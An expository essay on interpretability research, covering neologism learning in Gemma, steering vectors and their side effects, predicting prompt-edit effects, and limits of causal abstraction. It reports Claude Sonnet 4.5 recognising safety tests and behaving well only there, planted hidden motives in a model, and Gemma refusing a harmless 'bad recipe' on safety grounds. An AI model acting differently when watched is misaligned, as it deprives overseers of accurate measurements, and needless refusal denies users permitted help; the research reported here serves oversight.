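In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one of them has. They see interpretability as a communication problem. When people need to discuss a complicated new idea often, they usually invent a word for it, such as "doomscrolling".

A useful word leaves out most of the detail but still conveys information. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever apply, and a word like "thing" applies too often to be informative. The researchers think interpretability needs the same balance. A full list of a network's calculations is too detailed, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is too vague to be much use for prediction.

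They argue that people couldn't easily build on a concept they had to describe at length, though they accept the objection, which they expect from some readers, that a long enough description in ordinary English may be able to express any concept. Someone who had to describe a house every time, instead of naming it, would find it hard to come up with "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also doubt that machines' concepts will converge on human ones as systems improve, since a system with abilities nobody else has probably knows things nobody else knows.

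Cappelen and Dever objected that it is too easy to define "gloobish" as whatever a system has found. Hewitt and his colleagues agree that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and say that the learner must also be able to grasp it. They add a way to give the machine a word as well, so that people can use the word in requests and ask the machine what it means.

### How a model learns a word

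Hewitt and colleagues tested this on Gemma in the study that produced the odd use of "lack". A word's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it in the model. The method has five steps:

1. Add a new word to the vocabulary and copy its embedding from an ordinary word, such as "accurate".
2. Take everyday questions and add "Give me a [new word] answer" to each. Pair every question with one reply that has the desired quality and one that doesn't.
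3. Adjust the new word's embedding until the model prefers the first kind of reply. Leave every other number in the model alone.
4. Ask the model what the new word means. The researchers call its answer a self-verbalization.
5. Put that answer into a request in place of the new word, and check whether the replies change in the same way. This is plug-in evaluation.

Because only the embedding changes, the model works exactly as before whenever the new word isn't used. The training replies never define the word, so the model has to work out a description of flattery, for example, from examples of flattering answers.

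For each concept, the researchers measured how much a word or description closed the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the training examples. For instance, Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that produced replies averaging 22 sentences would close (42.9 − 22)/(42.9 − 1.2), or about 50%, of the gap. A result above 100% means the replies went further than the examples.

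| Quality of the replies | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The researchers got the descriptions by asking Gemma twelve questions about each word and having a Gemini model summarise the replies as an instruction. Most of the descriptions worked well, which is surprising because Gemma had only ever seen the words in requests.

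However, plug-in evaluation measures a description's effect, and two descriptions can have the same effect without meaning the same thing. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, to refuse, or to make spelling mistakes. Such replies count as wrong answers, so the description scores highly whether or not it matches what the new word means to Gemma. The researchers also suspect that Gemini sometimes identified habits in Gemma's replies, such as saying "like" a lot, that Gemma had not described.

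### Machine-only synonyms

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word the researchers had labeled single-sentence. They first took this for a failure, but when they asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it answered "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer in plain English didn't produce the same clipped tone, so in this respect "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' label did.

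On the measure above, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. It also had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, which gave the recipe in four short sentences instead of its usual long, formatted answer. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see no relation between them but they have similar effects on models. They considered whether Gemma might be confusing "lack" with a word like "laconic", but the two don't share any tokens.

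Some odd synonyms may reflect what remained of a word's starting meaning rather than an alien concept. The word for short replies started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for wrong replies started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "small" and "tiny". "Tiny" still closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers, but asking for a tiny answer could easily produce a bad one for ordinary reasons. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, because the word it was a synonym for also started as "accurate".

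### Words for a machine's own concepts

People chose all the concepts in the table and taught them to the model. In an earlier experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn a concept from Gemma instead. Gemma scored its own replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word to mean the kind it scored highly. When they asked for replies that were "extremely" good in this sense, the average score was 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused on safety grounds to give a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, and refusals were often the replies it scored lowest. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards, but nothing that would be hard to say in English.

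In the later study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for a more foreign concept, replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a standard reply. People could not easily judge this by reading. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when the request contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Gemma had therefore partly learned which replies Gemini rates as more probable, but the experiment didn't test whether people could learn this too.

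Other researchers have had mixed results with new words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B, a small open model, one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The first word closed 95.5% of the gap and the second closed 69.2%. Instructions in plain English closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so these words expressed nothing that English couldn't. When both words were in the same request, the one for children's answers closed only 23.4%, which makes it seem less likely that people could combine new words freely.

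When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to explain the children's word, its replies sometimes included other invented words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself. If a model defined an alien concept using more invented words, people would have to learn those too.

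The same approach can sometimes find a meaning that people can't see in the data. When a language model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, a copy of the model trained on those numbers can start to prefer cats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used such lists for four animals. Without changing the model, they replaced its instructions with 128 embeddings trained to make the numbers easier to predict. They then asked the model to put these embeddings into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers.

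The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Text found by seven other search methods never did. This is good evidence that a model can put into words a pattern that looks meaningless to people. However, the model often gave a standard instruction to be helpful instead, so the method searched through many candidate sentences to make the process more reliable. The hidden meaning was also an ordinary one. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned.

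### How much context people could acquire

A new word's effects depend on the rest of the model, which stays the same when the word is added. People can use the word without understanding how the model produces those effects. For example, they know that "lack" makes some models brief, but not why. If a model's next version responded differently to the word, they would find out only by trying it.

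The grandmasters learned something new, but it was very close to what they already knew. With a more foreign system, even the best human experts might be beginners, and they would need to learn many other concepts before the one they wanted, as students of set theory do. That could take years, and by then the system might have changed. Neither line of research has tried to teach a long series of alien concepts that build on each other.

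Some concepts could also be too large for human memory. Suppose a system treats a chess position as dangerous when an odd number of 30 conditions hold. Anyone who understood the conditions could learn this rule in a minute and check it with a pencil. But they would be unlikely to discover it from examples, and even with practice they might never be able to apply it fast enough to use it in a game.

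## Testing whether an interpretation predicts behaviour

People can test their understanding of a machine's concept by predicting what the machine will do in a situation they did not use to form that understanding. They can do this whether they have learned the concept or only have a label for it. This test is stricter than checking whether a description fits the activations.

Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a user's animation code. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave incorrect ranges such as 2 to 9.

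Someone could correctly say that Gemma's activations represent a maximum and a minimum, or predict that Gemma will probably repeat its mistake on the same prompt, without knowing what causes the mistake. Someone who thinks the input names misled Gemma can also predict that the mistake should disappear if the inputs are called a and b instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, and Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. With the original names, Gemma was wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone, so the rest of the code hardly mattered.

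A more accurate copy of a model's activations can produce a less accurate output. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to change a model's activations halfway through, so that a run on one prompt would behave like a run on a slightly different prompt. Some networks were trained to match the other run's activations, and others to match its output probabilities. In a DeepSeek model, matching the activations removed 20.4% of the difference in output probabilities, while matching the outputs removed 47.8%. In a Gemma 4 model, matching the activations could leave the outputs further from the target than making no change. Natural language autoencoders may have the same problem, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations.

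### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen and colleagues built a large test from cases like Gemma's mistake. They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, picked out unexpected behaviour and investigated it by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the researchers collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred.

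They then wrote claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate had changed by at least 50 points and false if it had changed by 15 or less. They left out the cases in between. The claim about renaming max and min was true because the rate fell from 87% to 3%.

Claude Opus 4.8 read each original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two other models making the predictions. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the scores were:

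| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues also varied how often Opus could use the tools and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to find better prompts and settings, but neither made a difference.

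The tools did affect Opus's predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't mentioned this channel, but the prompt listed it as the default setting for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had produced xqc as an example of a famous streamer, and that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up the channel. The descriptions may have been right about what the activations represented, but Opus inferred the wrong cause from them.

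In another case, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can generate text. Opus correctly inferred from this that telling Gemma the chatbot had to reply in natural language wouldn't help. This is only weak evidence for the tool, because anyone who leaned towards predicting "no effect" would also have been right.

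### Missing information or inadequate tools

The activations may not contain the information needed for these predictions, or the tools may fail to extract it.

Activations may lack some of the information needed to predict behaviour, because they show what happened on one prompt, while the claims are about what would happen on another. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer whenever it sees either of two cues, and a prompt contains both. The activations may represent both cues clearly, yet removing one would not change the answer. Predicting this requires knowing how later layers combine the cues, which depends on the network's parameters. Someone who could read h but didn't know what multiplied it had the same problem. A tool that analysed circuits might do better, but Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations.

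Bazzani and Mossing suspected that information was also missing in their test with misleading hints, and a further experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives this some support. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples to predict how edits would affect Qwen, then trained both to predict how edits would affect Llama. If a model could use information in its own activations, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. However, Belinda Li and colleagues had found such an advantage for the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints, so a larger set of examples might also reveal one here.

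On the other hand, the tools clearly leave out which part of the prompt caused the behaviour, which would help if the activations contained it. In the 479 claims where an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but most of them repeated what Opus could already see in the conversation. Adding these clues to Opus's predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

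This may also explain why the same kinds of tools helped researchers find hidden motives, such as the one they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku. A description that mentions reward models stands out when the user has only asked for an omelette recipe. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so a description that mentions it reveals little. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training tools on their data to report causes, which would directly test whether the activations contain them.

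Nobody knows the best possible score on this test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The researchers didn't let Opus change any activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

### Intervening on activations

When researchers can change activations, they can test an interpretation more directly:

1. Say what an element represents and predict how the output will differ if it changes.
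2. Replace the element's activation with one from another run, which researchers call activation patching, or add a chosen direction to it, which they call steering.
3. Compare the new output with the prediction.
4. Make a similar change to something unrelated, to check that any disturbance wouldn't have had the same effect.

Im and colleagues used patching to study how a suggestion affects a model's moral judgements. They gave two models descriptions of personal disputes, sometimes adding a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's agreement with the community's verdicts from 72.3% to 62.5%, and Gemma 4's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The researchers found that the DeepSeek model acknowledged the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses, and Gemma in only 4 of 500.

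The researchers used the small networks they had trained to imitate the suggestion's presence or absence to find where it had its effect. The most important changes were often at tokens for spaces, punctuation and the words of the question, rather than at the words that made the argument. They therefore predicted that the original model's activations at those tokens would carry much of the suggestion's influence. They copied these activations from a run without the suggestion into a run with it, and the output probabilities moved towards those of the run without it. In one example, Gemma became more likely to say that the writer felt "guilt" after an apology and less likely to say "suspicious".

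This is good evidence because the final test changed the original model and didn't rely on the networks used to decide where to look. Few people would have thought to look at the spaces. The experiment shows where the influence travels, but not what those activations mean.

### How reliably steering works

Researchers usually steer a model towards a behaviour by taking the average activation for examples with the behaviour, subtracting the average for examples without it, and adding the difference to the model's activations. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The difference is (2, −1), and adding it to an activation of (0, 4) gives (2, 3). If this direction represents honesty, adding it should make the model more likely to answer honestly on any input.

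An interpretation often fails to predict behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, towards 36 behaviours. Steering helped on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. The average effect can therefore support an interpretation that does no better than chance at predicting whether steering will work on a particular input. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. Much stronger steering nearly always moved the probabilities, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

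Researchers can partly predict which behaviours will be easy to steer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the groups' total variance, which measures how widely individual activations vary around those averages. For example, if the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 16/2 = 8. If each variance is 16, the ratio falls to 16/32 = 0.5.

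Across six models and 38 sets of questions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, they recovered it more accurately when the ratio was higher. The result is useful because people can calculate the ratio before they steer anything. But all the questions were multiple choice and were about behaviours that people had already named and illustrated with examples.

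### Side effects and changed inputs

A direction can have the predicted effect and also change many other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusing requests, in three open models. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time and had another language model score the responses for all 67. Of the pairs they tested, each made up of a steered behaviour and another scored behaviour, 33% to 50% showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

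The steering effects often weren't symmetrical. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness increased the uncertainty expressed in responses, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made responses less thorough. Among pairs of directions that each affected the other's trait, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in these pairs. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

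Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating what would happen to a direction as it passed through the network. From ordinary responses, without any steering, they learned a linear map W from one layer's activations to those a few layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. If v is the direction they plan to add, the predicted effect on that behaviour is

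r · (Wv)

Among the 10% of side effects that this formula predicted would be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of an effect less accurately than a prediction based only on which behaviours tend to change. Still, this comes close to meeting the strict standard, because the researchers predicted the effects of changes before making them. It is also evidence against the idea that activations contain no information about such effects, although the map also draws on knowledge of how the layers are connected.

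The same study gives some evidence about how well probes work on different kinds of input. It used six kinds of prompt: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and requests that might be harmful. The researchers considered a probe reliable if it scored at least 0.76 on at least five of the six kinds, using the same scale as in the test of edited prompts. In the three models, the probes for 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 behaviours (55% to 69%) met this standard.

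These figures probably overstate how well the probes would do in entirely new situations, because the probes were trained on responses to all six kinds of prompt. The chess probes that became less accurate on shuffled starting positions were given a harder test.

### Why passing a causal test isn't enough

Researchers can also use interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A network could solve this by storing whether the second sentence starts with the friend named first or second, then predicting the other friend's name.

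To test this idea, researchers look for a mapping that identifies which part of the activation stores the order. They replace that part with the corresponding part from a sentence in which the first name is repeated. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi". The more often the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such replacements, the better the algorithm seems to fit. Researchers call an algorithm that fits in this way a causal abstraction of the network.

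Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that does the task if there is no limit on how complex the mapping between them can be. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order.

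A small example shows why the complexity of the mapping matters. Suppose a network has to determine whether two coins match, and someone claims that a certain layer stores the first coin. There are four possible inputs, each with its own activation. To "change the first coin" from heads to tails, a complex mapping can identify both coins from the activation and replace it with the activation for tails and the same second coin. The network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This would work even if the layer had already computed whether the coins matched and kept only useless traces of the coins themselves. It would work equally well for the claim that the layer stores the second coin.

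Sutter and colleagues found that this problem can arise in practice. Using the task with names, they trained complex mappings on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm fitted perfectly even when the models had random parameters and couldn't do the task. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but one of the mappings fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Much of the fit must therefore have come from the mapping itself.

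The mapping passed tests on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new situations can therefore expose a false interpretation if the situations differ enough from those used in training.

Philosophers have long worried about a similar problem. Some argued that almost any physical object could count as running almost any program if people could interpret its states however they liked. Others hoped that requiring the right causes and effects would prevent this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that Sutter's theorem undermines that hope unless there is also some limit on how the states can be interpreted.

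The usual limit is to allow only linear mappings, as most probes do. With linear mappings, the fit was close to perfect only in fully trained models, a result that seems much more sensible. But this limit assumes that networks represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces. A linear mapping may miss a concept that a network represents in another way.

The choice between linear and more complex mappings can change what researchers conclude. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cases where two pairs of items both matched or both didn't from cases where only one pair matched. With linear mappings, the results of the separate comparisons seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with more complex mappings. Researchers who used only linear mappings might conclude that the network had stopped storing these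 results, but if they used complex ones, they couldn't be sure that the mapping itself hadn't produced them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two.

This is a serious difficulty for an alien concept. Researchers have some evidence about how language models represent familiar concepts, and even those representations include curves as well as straight lines. Researchers have much less reason to assume that a model will represent a concept nobody has identified as a straight line.

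A linear mapping can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that it can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable they are looking for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm after interventions doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### The case for partial understanding

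Even if researchers can't give a complete and certain account, they can still ask whether a partial one is useful. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the network that adds on a circle, now argues for this approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says his team starts from something that would make advanced AI safer and looks for a related task they can measure on today's models. They may follow their curiosity at first, but after about two weeks they try to find a task that shows whether they have learned anything true and useful.

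Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests, but researchers found that it was recognising the tests. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it. Claude then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so researchers could resume measuring its behaviour. Nanda points out that they did this without a near-complete understanding of the network.

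If a model behaves worse after researchers subtract a direction, it may be because the model no longer detects that it is being tested or because the direction also affects some other behaviour. Ong's results suggest also subtracting other directions of the same size, which would help to separate these explanations.

Nanda's team also changed its view of sparse autoencoders after testing them on measurable tasks. The team had spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning much about whether the method was useful. On practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering worked better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change.

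Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by tools that suggest explanations. They looked at four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour, including Claude's replies in Russian to English messages. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. This suggests that researchers need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them, at least when the explanation is one people would recognise.

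A list of familiar guesses might not include an alien concept. The methods that do best on today's tasks would also be hardest to apply to such a concept. To subtract the direction for "being in a test", someone had to write prompts about being in a test, and nobody could write such prompts for a concept they had never thought of. Good results on measurable tasks could therefore lead researchers towards methods that depend on human concepts, and researchers would have little warning from those results if newer systems began to rely on other concepts.

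Nanda answers in part that better models make better tests possible. A year before the work on Claude, he says, researchers couldn't have studied how a model behaves when it recognises a test. They can also repeat their measurements on each new model instead of assuming that old results still hold. But the tasks may need replacing. Bazzani and Mossing warn that their tests of Qwen's latent knowledge wouldn't work on a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.8.

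Karvonen and colleagues defend these tasks as substitutes for questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. They argue that a tool that fails on cases people can check is less likely to work on cases they can't. Success on checkable cases is weaker evidence about the others, because people tend to understand the cases they can check.

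The same applies to the finding that reading the conversation was enough. Opus could predict Gemma's behaviour fairly well partly because both models learned from human writing, and because English could describe all the edits and behaviours. If a system learned mainly from its own experience, an observer might learn much less from a record of its inputs and outputs. Tools that read activations could then help more, but there would also be fewer familiar concepts for them to find.
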